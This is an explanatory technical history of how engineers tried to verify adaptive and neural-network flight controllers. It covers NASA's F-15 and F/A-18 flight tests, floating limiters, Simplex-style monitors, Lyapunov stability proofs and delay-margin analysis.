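The error bar describes uncertainty about the weights, assuming the network has the right form. Suppose the one-weight network learns from ten noise-free readings of the curve tanh(x), five at 0.5 and five at −0.5. It fits a slope of about 0.92, which is very accurate at those inputs. At an input of 3 it predicts 2.76 ± 0.42, but the correct value is 0.995, so the error is more than four times the error bar. The formula correctly widened the bar away from the data, but it could not account for the possibility that the relationship was not a straight line.

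A sigma-pi network can fail in the same way. If damage makes the pitching moment depend on something that is not among the network's inputs, the tool can only measure uncertainty in the existing weights. Jacklin and colleagues note that the tool also cannot distinguish a local minimum from the best solution. The Hessian measures how sharply the error curves around the current weights, and the curve can be sharp at either kind of minimum. This mainly concerns networks with hidden layers, because with a fixed set of data, the error function S above has only one minimum for a sigma-pi network.

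An incorrect noise setting can also make the error bar misleading. If engineers set the noise variance in the original example to 0.0025 when it is really 0.01, the error bar at 0.5 shrinks from ±0.21 to ±0.10. It then contains about 67% of new readings instead of 95%, even though the program is running as written.

Even an accurate measure needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Liu and colleagues explain that moving the novelty boundary outwards reduces the number of outliers the detector can find, and that engineers must test the threshold for each application. Moving the boundary inwards causes false alarms. A detector that checked 20 points a second and wrongly flagged one normal point in a thousand would raise 72 false alarms an hour.

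Choosing a safe response to an alarm may be the hardest part of the problem. In the canard test, the error bar was widest soon after the failure and narrowed as the network learned. A simple rule that disengaged the network whenever the bar became too wide could have stopped it before it could help. Freezing the weights at that moment would be no better, because they would be only partly adapted. A conventional controller is a safe fallback only if it can fly the damaged aircraft. Yerramalla (2005), in *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks*, derived a way to predict how many learning cycles a network needs to return to a stable state after a disturbance of a given size, which could help engineers decide how long to wait.

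If the aircraft's safety depends on a monitor, the monitor is flight-critical too. Engineers have to verify its code, settings, speed on the flight computer and behaviour when a sensor fails. This is easier than verifying every set of weights the network might learn, because the monitor's program and thresholds can stay fixed. But the Confidence Tool's results also depend on the data it has received in flight, so testers still need to test it with many sequences of flight data.

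Using several monitors helps only if they fail in different ways, but the novelty detector and the validity index can both receive data from the same faulty sensor. Jacklin and colleagues expected certification to require a combination of analysis, tools and simulation. However, they repeated Heimdahl's warning about N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of the same program. Nobody knows how much more confidence several methods justify than one.

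## Limiting the network's authority in flight, 2002 to 2011

When Dryden cleared the Generation 2 networks to fly in 2006, it relied on conventional code rather than a confidence measure to protect the pilot. The code limited what the networks could command, whatever they had learned. The team had also tried to prove mathematically that the controller was stable, but Burken and Larson report in *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (2009) that the attempt was inconclusive.

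### One research computer beside four redundant channels

Each of the flight computers' four channels had separate processors for the conventional control laws and the experimental dynamic inversion controller. The neural networks ran on a single research computer outside this system. Larson, Burken and colleagues explain in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (2009) that this "single-string" arrangement simplified the hardware and software but added risk, because nothing could outvote a faulty command.

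The team therefore assumed that any network command could go "hard over" at any time, meaning it could drive a control surface rapidly to an extreme position and hold it there. Two requirements limited the harm this could do. When the network disengaged, the pilots would accept a jolt of no more than 0.5 g sideways or 2 g vertically, measured from steady flight. Loads on the airframe had to stay within 80% of the design limit, which left a margin for errors in the loads model and uncertainty about the adaptive controller.

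Pilots had three ways to disengage the system by hand. Engaging it was deliberately slower and took up to 14 switch and button presses, according to Bomben, Smolka and colleagues in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*. The control room cleared each selection beforehand and checked it afterwards against data from the aircraft. The flight computers also compared checksums of the files that held the limiter settings and locked out the experimental mode if they did not match.

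The first automatic monitor tracked the aircraft's motion. It returned control to the conventional laws if, for example, the angle of attack went outside −4 to 12 degrees, the Mach number outside 0.55 to 0.95, or the altitude outside 15,000 to 35,000 feet. Pilots could choose between two sets of limits, with maximum vertical accelerations of 2.1 g and 5 g.

This monitor reacted too late to a runaway command. When the engineers simulated a hard-over command in pitch, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the sideways acceleration violated the pilots' requirement but stayed below the monitor's limit, so the network stayed engaged. The engineers needed to stop a bad command before the aircraft responded to it.

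The team also tried to run a loads model aboard the aircraft to disengage the network if any part of the structure came under too much load. The model predicted 45 loads at 20 places and needed more memory than the flight processor had. Bomben and colleagues later concluded that it would not have been accurate enough anyway, because the team had to keep adjusting it after flights. The team instead used it on the ground to choose safe manoeuvres and to watch the loads from the control room.

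### The floating limiter

The solution was a "floating limiter", which ran 80 times a second in the redundant flight computers. It placed a moving window around each network command, and worked as follows:

1. While the command stays inside the window, it passes through unchanged, however fast it moves.
2. The window drifts towards the command, so that it stays centred on it, but only at a limited speed.
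3. If the command reaches the edge of the window, the limiter holds it there. The command can then move only as fast as the window drifts.
4. At the same moment, the limiter signals the network to stop learning and starts a persistence counter.
5. If the command stays at the edge until the counter runs out, the flight computers disengage the network.
6. If the command crosses a fixed outer limit, they disengage it immediately.

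The network's commands are angular accelerations, so the window is in degrees per second squared and its drift in degrees per second cubed. Larson and colleagues give these settings for a stabilator jammed at its trim position, the angle it holds in steady flight:

| Setting | Roll | Pitch | Yaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window (deg/s²) | 200 | 52 | 0.10 |
| Outer limit (deg/s²) | 775 | 300 | 0.2 |
| Drift before the failure (deg/s³) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
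| Drift during the 3-second transition (deg/s³) | 150 | 50 | 0.03 |
| Drift afterwards (deg/s³) | 500 | 90 | 0.01 |
| Persistence time (s) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The drift changes because an undamaged aircraft needs almost no help from the network, while a newly damaged one may need a lot. The engineers tuned all these values in Dryden's simulator until the aircraft met the acceleration and load requirements.

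### Following a runaway command

Suppose the left stabilator has been jammed at trim for more than three seconds and the network is sending a steady pitch command of 20 deg/s². If the window extends 52 deg/s² on either side of that command, it runs from −32 to 72 deg/s². A fault in the research computer then makes the command jump to 250 deg/s² and stay there.

The faulty command of 250 is below the outer limit of 300, so the flight computers do not disengage the network at once. The limiter passes on 72 instead, stops the learning and starts the counter. Over the next tenth of a second, or eight cycles, the edge of the window drifts up at 90 deg/s³, from 72 to 81. The counter then runs out, and the flight computers disengage the network and blend back to the conventional control laws over one second. The controller never receives a pitch command above 81 from the network. If the faulty command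 had jumped to 400, the flight computers would have disengaged the network immediately.

Larson and colleagues simulated hard-over commands from level flight, where the normal acceleration is 1 g:

| Simulated failure | Peak vertical acceleration with limiter | Without limiter | Peak sideways acceleration with limiter | Without limiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canard movement reversed and halved | 2.5 g | 11 g | under 0.25 g | 2.5 g |
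| Left stabilator jammed at trim | 2.5 g | 8.5 g | under 0.25 g | 1.75 g |

With the limiter, the change in vertical acceleration was about 1.5 g, within the pilots' 2 g limit. Without it, loads on the forward fuselage exceeded 200% of the design limit in the canard case and reached about 150% in the other case.

A runaway command could come at any point in a manoeuvre, so the team repeated the test at half-second intervals through rolls, tight turns and roll reversals. A 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. If any run exceeded 80% of the design limit, the team did not fly that test condition. They made an exception only if further analysis showed that the preprogrammed stick movements had partly caused the result and new runs with a real pilot's recorded inputs stayed within the limit.

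The team tested the software conventionally, with a scripted test for each requirement. The test conductor and a witness both judged whether each test passed. The team could fix some failures with just a new settings file. It left minor faults unfixed and gave pilots procedures to work around them, which is easier to justify for two trained test pilots than for an airline fleet.

### Flying with a jammed stabilator

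The stabilators provide most of the F-15's pitch and roll control. If one jams, pulling the stick back produces half the usual pitching moment and also rolls the aircraft. Two pilots flew with this failure at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet. In one task they held formation beside an F-18, and in another they kept a gunsight on an F-18 in a steady 3 g turn.

The pilots rated handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best. Ratings below 4 count as Level 1, 4 to 6 as Level 2 and 7 to 9 as Level 3, where the deficiencies are major. The team's target was to improve the handling of the failed aircraft by one whole level. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, give these ratings for precise tracking in formation:

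| Stabilator position | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

On the first flight, shown in Pilot A's first row, the pilot rated the failed aircraft 5 and described "a real huge PIO tendency". In PIO, or pilot-induced oscillation, the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response get out of step and feed each other. An unrelated fault ended that flight before the team could turn the network on. On a later flight, Pilot A rated the same failure 3 without the network, the same rating as with it. If the team had compared only the first rating with the rating with the network on, the network would have appeared to meet its target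 because of the pilot's own learning. Bomben and colleagues suggested using guest pilots who had not practised on the smaller failures.

Adaptation made the handling worse for Pilot B. With the network on, very aggressive corrections in pitch led to an oscillation in roll. In the 3 g turn with the stabilator 2 degrees from trim, Pilot B's rating for precise tracking worsened from 2.5 to 6 in pitch and from 3 to 6 in roll.

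Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the roll problem by putting the weights recorded in flight into a linear model and changing them one at a time. A weight of 0.33 in the pitch network, which fed roll commands into pitch, reduced unwanted pitching but distorted the roll response. When they changed one weight in the roll network from −0.15 to −0.5 in the model, the normal roll response returned.

The network had not made this change itself because, during the oscillation, the errors reaching that roll weight stayed inside a "dead zone", a range of errors that the network ignored. The engineers had given each learning input a dead zone to stop the network from adapting constantly to small errors. They had set these zones to 120% of the errors seen during moderately aggressive simulated flying without a failure. In pitch, another weight reached its permitted limit, which may have prevented the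 network from improving the handling further.

There were also benefits. Pilot A found the aircraft less sluggish with the stabilator 2 degrees from trim, and measurements showed about 30% less unwanted roll when the pilot moved the stick in pitch. But these benefits were inconsistent, and pilots had adapted surprisingly well to the unwanted roll without help. Bomben and colleagues thought that eliminating the oscillations might matter more for a safe return than reducing the coupling between pitch and roll.

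The limiter and the switch back to conventional control worked well. The transients were all benign when pilots engaged or disengaged the system. Loads were mostly below 70% of the design limit, though a few reached 84% on the ailerons, whose actuators were too weak to damage the structure. The limiter did not trip during normal flying but tripped a few times when pilots flew aggressively. By 2009, Burken and Larson had counted 14 trips.

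### Canard failures and stability margins

In 2006 the team also flew with the destabilising canard failures it had simulated earlier, using multipliers as low as −0.5. The network improved both pilots' ratings for precise tracking in formation, from 3 to 2 and from 4 to 2, but worsened Pilot B's rating for sideways tracking in the 3 g turn from 3 to 4. The failure was milder than the simulator had predicted, so the network had less to correct.

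Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes later flights with larger failures. The gain margins below are for reductions in control gain.

| Canard multiplier | Gain margin, network off | Network on | Phase margin, network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5.3 dB | 6.3 dB | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 3.1 dB | 6.5 dB | 41° | 47° |
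| −1.25 | 2.5 dB | 4.6 dB | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 1.7 dB | 5.0 dB | 17° | 46° |
| −1.75 | 0.6 dB | not flown | 12° | not flown |

At −1.5, losing 18% of the control gain would have made the aircraft unstable without the network, compared with 44% with it. This is the strongest evidence from the F-15 flights that learning helped, because it comes from measured responses and does not depend on how accustomed a pilot had become to the failure.

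Bosworth calculated the margins with each weight fixed at its average value during the measurement, so they apply only to those weights. At −1.5 the weights had not settled. They kept changing as the pilot repeated the test manoeuvre, until one reached its limit. The extra adaptation made the aircraft follow its reference model more closely, but it also raised the control gain. This reduced the margin against further gain increases and could eventually have caused structural vibrations. The network measured only tracking error, which would not reveal the shrinking margin unless oscillations began.

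### A revised network

The next version, Generation 2a, removed a source of the oscillations. Burken, Hanson and colleagues explain in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that the old networks took the ordinary feedback controller's output as an input. This output came from the same tracking error that drove the learning. The two signals usually had the same sign, so the weight on that input tended to grow in one direction and raise the gain.

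Delay made this worse because network commands reached the flight computers four or five cycles (about 0.05 to 0.06 seconds) late. When the pilot moved the stick quickly, the delay left an error that learning could not remove. The weight kept growing, and the higher gain caused oscillations that produced more error.

The revised networks no longer used that input. Each axis had a single dead zone, which in roll covered errors of up to 2 degrees per second, and unneeded weights decayed towards zero. Learning also slowed during large manoeuvres. With one input B, the new learning speed would be

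G / (1 + rB²),

where G is the normal speed and r is a setting. If r = 1, an input of 0.5 leaves 80% of the normal speed, while an input of 3 leaves only 10%.

The team compared the versions in flight with the left stabilator jammed at trim:

| | No network | Generation 2 | Generation 2a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest roll-rate error, rolling from bank to bank | about 14 deg/s | about the same or worse | 7 deg/s |
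| Average rating, precise tracking in formation | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Burken and colleagues caution that they would need more ratings for a definitive result. The roll network in Generation 2a sent much larger commands than its predecessor. A limiter tuned tightly around the old network's commands could therefore have prevented the improvement.

### A simpler controller on the F/A-18

By 2009, flights had shown that adaptive control could help, but verification was still difficult. NASA asked industry, universities and other agencies for ideas, and one recommendation was to try simpler algorithms. The resulting experiment flew on an F/A-18 called the Full-scale Advanced Systems Testbed and finished in January 2011. Pavlock, Larson and Less write in *Flight Test Approach to Adaptive Control Research* that the experiment was meant to find out whether a very simple adaptive algorithm could pass traditional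 flight qualification and still make flight safer.

The controller did not use a neural network. Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, describe three versions that adjusted a few numbers in pitch and roll. In the simplest, the roll controller multiplied the measured roll rate p by an adaptive gain θ and added the result to its command. The gain changed at the rate

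dθ/dt = γep,

where e is the difference between the desired and actual roll rates and γ combines the constants that set the learning speed. Suppose γ = 0.001, the aircraft is rolling at 20 degrees per second and the reference model calls for 25. The gain then rises by 0.1 per second until the error disappears.

An engineer can follow every part of this calculation, but this version could still become unstable in the simulator. If the pilot moved the stick rapidly, or if one gain could not correct the failure, some error remained and the gain kept changing. Eventually the control surfaces could not move fast enough to follow the commands. The second version therefore slowed learning in large manoeuvres and damped oscillations in the gain. The third added another adaptive number in each axis to handle coupling between pitch and roll.

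The team limited the risk partly by restricting the software to a range of speeds and altitudes where, according to their analysis, even a hard-over control surface could not overload the aircraft. The software disengaged automatically if the aircraft left this range. They tuned the controllers for one condition within it, 240 knots at 25,000 feet. The F/A-18 also had a floating limiter and, unlike the F-15, duplicate research computers.

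Five pilots took part in ten research flights. Pavlock and colleagues report that all three versions reduced tracking errors when the simulated failure weakened the aircraft's natural damping in pitch or roll. The third version received the best ratings, although the aircraft was still harder to fly than it was without the failure. In another failure, sideways stick movements also pitched the aircraft. Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues report in *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity* that the third version improved handling in that case from Level 2 to Level 1.

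This is a good result for simple controllers, but it only partly answers the original question. The controllers passed NASA's checks for research flights at one speed and altitude, which is far less than an airliner would need. The simplest version was the easiest to verify, but it needed additions to cope with rapid flying, and the most complex addition helped most. Extra complexity usually means more verification, a trade-off that Schaefer and colleagues acknowledge.

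In flight, pilots also felt small, unwanted pitching motions while setting up for the gunsight task. The simulator tests had missed this problem because they had usually started with the aircraft already in position, leaving out the manoeuvring that caused it.

### What a limiter proves, and what it costs

Engineers could test the floating limiter like other flight software because its rules and settings were fixed. If the limiter works, a sudden runaway command cannot violate the acceleration and load requirements in the conditions engineers analysed, whatever the network has learned.

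Those results came largely from simulation. When Larson and colleagues fed the simulator a pilot's recorded inputs from a flight with a jammed stabilator, its response matched the real aircraft's very well. But the simulator had overestimated the effect of the canard failures, so a match in one case does not guarantee a match in others.

The limiter also does not stop every bad command. With a jammed stabilator, after the transition, a pitch command that rises at 80 deg/s³ stays inside the window, which drifts at 90 deg/s³. The command could go from zero to the outer limit of 300 deg/s² in under four seconds without tripping the limiter, and the pilot or the monitor on the aircraft's motion would have to intervene. A command that oscillates within the window also passes through. Pilot B's roll oscillation happened with the limiter in place, so a limiter can protect the structure while the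 aircraft remains unpleasant or difficult to fly.

Tighter limits would catch more bad commands, but they would also block useful ones. Suppose a damaged aircraft needs a pitch command that rises by 40 deg/s³ until it reaches 100 deg/s². The window keeps up at the transition setting of 50, so the network can help. With the setting for a healthy aircraft, the window moves at only 1 deg/s³. The command reaches the edge of the window after about 1.3 seconds, and the network disengages a tenth of a second later, when the command is only a little over halfway to 100 deg/s².

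On the F-15, the engineers avoided this problem because they had created the failures themselves. The flight computers had the type, size and start time of each failure in advance, so they could select a suitable drift rate. After a collision or an explosion, the aircraft would first have to detect the damage. Using the looser settings all the time could let a fault do more harm in an undamaged aircraft.

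Reversion has a similar weakness, because after real damage the conventional controller would have to fly with the stabilator still jammed. In the tests, the failures were commands in the experimental software, so returning to the conventional system also ended the failure. Even so, the team did not jam the stabilator more than 4 degrees from trim, because the sudden return to normal could have been too violent.

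### Simplex and the switching problem

In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby considers a more general version of this arrangement, Lui Sha's Simplex architecture. A certified controller defines a set of safe conditions, and an uncertified controller flies the aircraft within those conditions. A monitor calculates a Lyapunov function, a positive quantity that never increases while the certified controller is in charge. If the function reaches a preset limit, the certified controller takes over. The F-15's floating limiter monitored the network's commands instead. Later work on run-time assurance uses the same basic idea as Simplex.

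Rushby thinks Simplex could work well for undamaged aircraft. An airliner may need as many as 30 sets of controller gains, and engineers have to certify each set. With Simplex, they could certify a few crude controllers that only have to be safe, and let an adaptive controller improve the handling within the crude controllers' limits.

Damage is a harder case because it changes what the certified controller can do. Suppose this controller can recover a healthy aircraft from any pitch deviation up to 10 degrees, and the monitor switches to it at 8 degrees. If damage reduces the recoverable deviation to 4 degrees, the monitor will switch too late. By then, the adaptive controller may be the only one that can fly the aircraft, so engineers would want to disable the switch. Something must decide when to disable it, and a wrong decision on a healthy aircraft would remove its protection.

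The same difficulty arises if a conventional controller flies the healthy aircraft and an adaptive one takes over after damage. Rushby considers automatic switching "impossible to certify" and believes pilots would never use a manual switch. A certificate would have to state which kinds of damage the system covers, but almost any part of a wing or tail could break, and the broken part might come off cleanly or be left flapping. Rushby concludes that it is almost impossible to write useful assumptions about damage.

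This objection is strong for civil aircraft, though Rushby states the impossibility as an opinion, without proving it. The F-15 flights do not refute the objection, because test pilots switched the network on deliberately and knew which failures to expect. Rushby also questions how often adaptive control is the right remedy. Supporters of adaptive control cite the DC-10 that lost all its hydraulics near Sioux City and the Boeing 737 that crashed near Pittsburgh after its rudder went hard over, but in both cases Rushby would prefer a better-designed aircraft.

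If engineers still want adaptive control for damaged aircraft, Rushby thinks they will have to verify the adaptive controller itself. One approach is to prove that the controller's conventional part keeps the aircraft stable as long as the adaptation is small, and that the adaptation stays small as long as the conventional part works properly. A monitor could enforce this limit on adaptation in normal flight, and the crew could remove the limit as a last resort.

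## Proving that a learning controller stays stable, 2003 to 2012

A limiter or a backup controller can protect an aircraft from bad learning, but neither shows that the learning works. To verify the adaptive controller itself, engineers usually try to prove that it is stable. Most of their proofs use a method that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892. They look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never increases as the system runs, like the one a Simplex monitor calculates. For a marble rolling in a bowl, that quantity is its energy, which friction can only reduce. An engineer who finds such a function can tell, without calculating the system's path, that its motion will stay bounded.

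### A proof for one adaptive loop

Let x be an aircraft's pitch rate, and write x′ for the rate at which x changes. The aircraft and its controller are

x′ = ax + u, with u = −kx + r,

where r is the pilot's command and k is a gain that the software adjusts. Nobody knows a, because damage has changed it. A reference model, xₘ′ = −aₘxₘ + r, describes the response the designers want. The aircraft would match it exactly if k were k* = a + aₘ. The tracking error is e = x − xₘ, and the learning rule is

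k′ = γex,

where γ sets the learning speed. Subtracting the model from the aircraft gives e′ = −aₘe − (k − k*)x. The usual Lyapunov function adds the squared tracking error to the squared error in the gain:

V = e²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ).

Its rate of change is

V′ = −aₘe² − (k − k*)ex + (k − k*)ex = −aₘe².

The last two terms cancel, which is why designers chose this learning rule. V can never increase, so neither the error nor the gain can grow without limit. V falls whenever the error is nonzero and cannot go below zero, so the error must approach zero. This holds for any constant a and any starting gain, and the software does not need the values of a or k*.

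The proof leaves out a lot that a pilot would care about. Suppose that a = 1 and aₘ = 2, so the correct gain is 3. The gain starts at zero, the pilot gives no command, and a gust disturbs the aircraft. These equations have an exact solution:

| Size of gust | Learning speed γ | Largest deviation | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.24 | 3.24 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.14 | 2.41 |

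The deviation dies out in every case, as the proof requires. But in the first case it grows to ten times the size of the gust before the gain adjusts enough to reduce it. The proof guarantees only that the deviation will stay below about 3, and an engineer would need to know the correct gain to calculate this bound. The final gain depends on the gust and is never 3, because learning stops once the aircraft is steady.

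A pilot command that keeps varying would move the gain towards its correct value, but the proof does not limit how long this takes. Nguyen, Ishihara and colleagues simulated a similar loop with a steadily oscillating command in *Bounded Linear Stability Analysis* (2009). The learned weight took about 40 seconds to reach its correct value.

Faster learning, which comes from a larger γ, improves everything in this example. But the proof's equations leave out noise and delay, so making γ as large as possible would be dangerous on a real aircraft.

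### Stability of the DCS network

The West Virginia group began applying Lyapunov's method to the DCS network in 2003. Liu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of stability. A system is stable if it stays near a solution when it starts near one, asymptotically stable if it also approaches that solution, and globally asymptotically stable if it approaches the solution from any starting point. The group proved that DCS has the strongest kind, global asymptotic stability, but only while the network learns from a fixed set of data. Yerramalla also derived stability proofs for sigma-pi networks, the type in the Generation 2 controller, with the same restriction.

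The proof holds only while the data are fixed, as an example with a single cell shows. If the cell moves a tenth of the way towards a fixed target at each step, the squared distance between them shrinks by 19% per step. That squared distance is a Lyapunov function, and the cell is certain to converge on the target. If the target also moves by 0.001 at each step, the cell ends up trailing it by 0.01. If a failure makes the target jump, the function jumps too, and the proof does not apply again until the target stops moving.

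The network has to learn when a failure occurs, so the group turned the proof into a monitor that calculates such functions in flight. Liu and colleagues used four of these functions instead of several dozen graphs of individual inputs and outputs. Each function compares distances within the network with distances in the incoming data, and together they cover the movement of cells and changes in the links between them. The group also suggested saving computing time by switching the monitor off in conditions the proofs had already shown to be safe.

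They tested the monitor on the same two simulated F-15 failures as the novelty detector. All four functions stayed low before each failure and jumped when it occurred. The functions fell back near zero in about 2.5 seconds with the stuck stabilator, but recovery took longer with the damaged aileron.

The tests show that the monitor detects a failure and tracks the network's recovery. However, learning succeeded in both flights, so the tests do not show how the monitor would behave if learning never settled. A low reading means only that the network matches its data. If a broken sensor supplied steady but false values, the network would learn them and the monitor's reading would fall. Yerramalla therefore treats stability as a heuristic measure of correctness.

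The DCS proof also covers only a network and a stream of data, so it omits the feedback through the aircraft in the complete Generation 1 loop. The proof for the one-gain loop includes the aircraft, but only as a single equation.

### Jacklin's objections

In 2008 Jacklin questioned whether certifiers should give much credit to stability proofs. These proofs require an equation for the aircraft at every flight condition of interest, and if damage changes that equation, they no longer show whether the aircraft is stable. Jacklin made the same criticism of barrier certificates, a related method for proving that a system never enters an unsafe region.

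Jacklin's objection is too broad as stated, since the proof above works without knowing a. If damage changes a once, k* and V jump to new values and the argument starts again from there. But the proof assumes that the equation keeps its form. If damage reversed the effect of the control, so that x′ = ax − u, the same learning rule would still increase the gain, and each increase would make the deviation grow faster. Engineers cannot write down in advance the form of the equation for every kind of damage, so a narrower version of his objection still holds.

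Jacklin also pointed out that the proofs do not guarantee how fast the controller learns. Most of the designated representatives and FAA officials who approve software are not specialists in nonlinear control, so a proof that only experts understand may not convince them that the applicant has been careful enough. Newer software can find some Lyapunov functions automatically, but this does not make the proof easier for them to follow.

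Jacklin thought the mathematics, which he did not doubt, might never provide the assurance that certification needs, and he expected more of that assurance to come from high-fidelity simulation. One remaining gap was the lack of a measure of how close an adaptive controller is to instability.

### Noise, drift and leaks

Sensor noise can defeat the simple learning rule even when nothing is wrong with the aircraft. In steady flight with no command, xₘ is zero and the controller uses the same noisy measurement y for both e and x, so the rule becomes

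k′ = γy².

A square is never negative, so the gain can only rise, an effect engineers call parameter drift. With γ = 100 and noise of typical size 0.05, the gain rises by about 0.25 per second for as long as the flight lasts.

The common remedies give up perfect tracking in exchange for a guarantee that the error and the gain stay bounded. Nguyen and colleagues describe two that add a leak to the learning rule. The first, σ-modification, changes it to

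k′ = γ(ex − σk).

With σ = 0.001 and the same noise, the gain levels off at about 2.5. But the leak keeps pulling the gain down even when there is no noise, so in the example with a = 1, the deviation settles at √(σa), or about 0.03, instead of going to zero.

In the second remedy, e-modification, the leak is proportional to the size of the error, so it falls to zero when the error does. The damping term L·|E|·W in the F-15's Generation 2 networks has this form. Designers can also use projection, which keeps each parameter within fixed limits.

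These laws partly answer Jacklin, because they allow for disturbances that the basic proof ignores. But staying bounded is a weak requirement, since an error bound of 20 degrees per second may be mathematically sound and still far too large for a safe landing. The designer also has to choose the size of the leak. More leakage makes the controller more robust but makes the aircraft follow commands less closely, and Nguyen and colleagues noted that there was no accepted metric for making this choice.

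### Why moving gains have no ordinary margins

Engineers find gain and phase margins from how a loop responds to steady oscillations. If the gains are constant, an oscillation produces a response at the same frequency with a fixed shift in timing, and doubling the input doubles the response. In an adaptive loop, the oscillation itself changes the gains, so the response is no longer proportional to the input and depends on what the controller has already learned. Jacklin therefore wrote that gain and phase margins have no meaning for a controller that is never constant.

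Margins do apply if the engineer freezes the gains or waits for them to settle, which is roughly what Bosworth did by averaging the F-15's weights. But engineers can learn little from those margins about the seconds just after a failure, when the gains are changing fastest. Many researchers instead used the time-delay margin, the longest extra delay the loop can have without becoming unstable. They could measure it directly in simulation by lengthening the delay until the loop was on the verge of instability.

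The simplest delayed loop is

x′ = −kx(t − τ),

where the controller responds to the value of x from τ seconds ago. At the limit of stability, x swings steadily back and forth without growing or shrinking. For that to happen, the swing's frequency must be k radians per second, and the delay must be a quarter of a cycle. The longest tolerable delay is therefore

τ = π/(2k).

The loop tolerates a delay of 0.314 seconds at k = 5 but only 0.079 seconds at k = 20. If noise raises the gain by 0.25 per second, as in the drift example, the gain goes from 5 to 20 in one minute. The F-15's network commands reached the flight computers 0.05 to 0.06 seconds late. That delay alone would make this simple loop unstable once the gain reached a value between 26 and 31.

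This is why the learning rate γ cannot be very large. Fast learning reduces the error in equations that leave out delay, but it also lets the gain grow quickly beyond the level at which the real loop stays stable.

### Estimating the delay margin

Nguyen and colleagues first compared methods on a loop with a constant gain, x′ = ax − kx(t − τ), for which the exact answer is

τ = arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²).

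The table gives their results in seconds for k = 2.

| Method | a = 1 | a = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact formula | 0.604 | 1.209 |
| First-order Taylor approximation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Padé approximation | 0.667 | 2 |
| Lyapunov–Razumikhin | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| Lyapunov–Krasovskii | no answer | no answer |

The Padé method replaces the delay with a ratio of polynomials, and in both cases it overestimates the margin, which is unsafe. The last two methods extend Lyapunov functions to systems with delay. They are safe but underestimate the margin, even though this loop is not adaptive. For an adaptive loop, an earlier method that combined Lyapunov's approach with a Padé approximation had given margins at least a thousand times smaller than those in simulation. Designing to such a small margin would make the controller almost useless.

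Their own method, bounded linear stability analysis, divides the flight into short windows, for example of one second. In each window it works as follows:

1. Multiply the learning speed by the average of x², to measure how strongly the controller was adapting.
2. Use this number to replace the learning rule with an approximate linear one.
3. Calculate a cautious estimate of the delay margin for the resulting linear loop.

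In the first window of a simulated test, the method estimated a margin of 0.344 seconds. The measured margin was about 0.407 seconds, so the estimate was close enough to be useful and low, which is the safe direction. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test with different values of the unknown parameter, the simulated margins were 20 to 30% larger than the average estimates. They also confirmed that the margin shrinks as the learning speed rises.

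The safe result depended partly on two errors offsetting each other. Solving the linear loop from step 2 exactly gave a margin of 0.591 seconds, about 45% too high. The cautious calculation in step 3 more than made up for this, but it isn't guaranteed to do so every time. The method also needs the value of the unknown parameter, so engineers have to repeat it over the plausible range. Each estimate describes a time window that has already passed.

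In this analysis, the margin depends on the learning speed multiplied by the average of x², so a controller can hold its margin roughly constant by learning more slowly when the aircraft is moving a lot. The F-15's Generation 2a networks and the later F/A-18 controllers slowed their learning during large manoeuvres in much the same way.

Engineers can also measure stability margins in flight. Jacklin describes a method that Dryden developed for the X-38, a prototype crew return vehicle. The software added small movements to the elevator and rudder commands at chosen frequencies and calculated the margins from the vehicle's response. The results agreed well with a detailed simulation. Jacklin suggests extending the method to adaptive controllers, but a measurement that takes several seconds would lag behind gains that change in less than a second.

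In 2017, Hussain, Yildiz and colleagues derived a delay margin that engineers can calculate before flight. *Computable Delay Margins for Adaptive Systems With State Variables Accessible* proves that a standard adaptive controller with projection keeps all its signals bounded for a range of delays, and gives an explicit formula for the upper limit. The result requires sensors for every variable that describes the aircraft's state, and again guarantees only bounded signals.

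### Optimal control modification

Nhan Nguyen's group at Ames took a different route and changed the learning rule so that its margins would be easier to calculate. Nguyen and Ishihara derived a new damping term by minimising the total squared tracking error. For the one-gain loop, the rule becomes

k′ = γx(e − νxk/aₘ),

where ν sets the damping. Unlike the leaks above, this damping grows with x², so it is strongest when the aircraft is moving most and the basic rule would learn fastest.

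The interesting case is very fast learning. If γ is huge, the gain quickly moves to the value that makes the bracket zero, where kx = aₘe/ν. The controller's command is then

u = −(aₘ/ν)e + r,

which is an ordinary controller with a constant gain of aₘ/ν. Nguyen, in *Asymptotic Linearity of Optimal Control Modification Adaptive Law with Analytical Stability Margins*, uses this property to calculate phase and delay margins by formula. With a = 1 and aₘ = 2, the choice of ν has these effects:

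| ν | Effective gain | Delay tolerated | Response to a constant command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.076 s | 16% too large |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0.28 s | 75% too large |

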